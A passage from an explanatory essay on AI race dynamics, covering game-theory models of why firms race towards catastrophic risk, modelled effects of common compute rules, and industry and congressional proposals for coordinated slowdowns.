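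The six-week delay was also too short to be a hard test. If it lowered Anthropic's annual growth rate by 50 percentage points relative to its rivals while it lasted, the company would end up about 6% smaller relative to them. The delay may even have saved Anthropic money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor cited by UA.News, thinks slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs much more than the last. A two-year delay while rivals continued would be more informative, but no company has tried one.

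Selection may work on people sooner than on companies. If worried employees leave and the rest stay, a company's staff become less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, but one resignation doesn't show that this is happening.

### Why companies race towards something they fear

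Economists have tried to explain why a company would hurry to build something it thinks might be catastrophic. Suppose two companies could each build a system that has a 40% chance of earning its builder $100 billion and a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company $100 billion, whoever built it.

A company with no rival would expect to lose $20 billion by building the system, so it wouldn't start. A company that is sure its rival will build the system anyway expects to lose $60 billion if it stays out and $40 billion if it races with an even chance of winning, so it races. Making the catastrophe ten times as costly doesn't change the decision, because the company faces the same risk of it whether it races or not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result in a more general model, in which the shared risk cancels out and deters nobody.

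Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms can race towards something with negative expected value. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they would be better off if nobody succeeded.

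As a result, some policies have unexpected effects. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make the technology safer, because they spend part of the extra money on safety. Limiting the supply of computers could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. UChicago Harris (2026), in a summary of the research, adds that a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too. It also explains why a company might sincerely want regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to cut corners on safety.

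In the numerical example, a promise to stay out would be enough if each company believed the other's, because a company that builds alone expects to lose $20 billion. If the chance of catastrophe were 20% instead of 60%, a lone builder would expect to gain $60 billion. Each company would then be tempted to break its promise, and they would need someone to enforce the agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people too readily assume the second case. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too.

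*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule might achieve. Its model follows three companies from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one rule sets how much of their computing power all three may spend on making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The extra time helps because safety research continues throughout and makes each later stage less dangerous.

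If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit disappears. A single company's sacrifice also adds little time unless it is large. Halving the share of computing power spent on research lengthens the 18 months to only about 22, because the total supply of computers keeps growing.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and describes them as illustrations. He also assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition in the model to match. So the model can't show that real competition is this strong. The contest for leadership accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, or about 44% if the risk at full speed is 25%. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates.

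Gan also applies the model to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, such an accord can reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe in the model would be about 54%.

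Amodei now wants Congress to set a common pace by requiring companies that train a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. OpenAI has proposed setting limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising them as safety methods improve, but it hasn't said what should happen to companies that break them. Critics suspect the leading companies want rules that would keep out newcomers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down at all.

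AI companies may not be free to agree on a slowdown, since such agreements between competitors can break laws against cartels. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. An American law would settle that question for American companies but would not bind companies abroad, so the pressure between states would remain unless their governments also reached an agreement.
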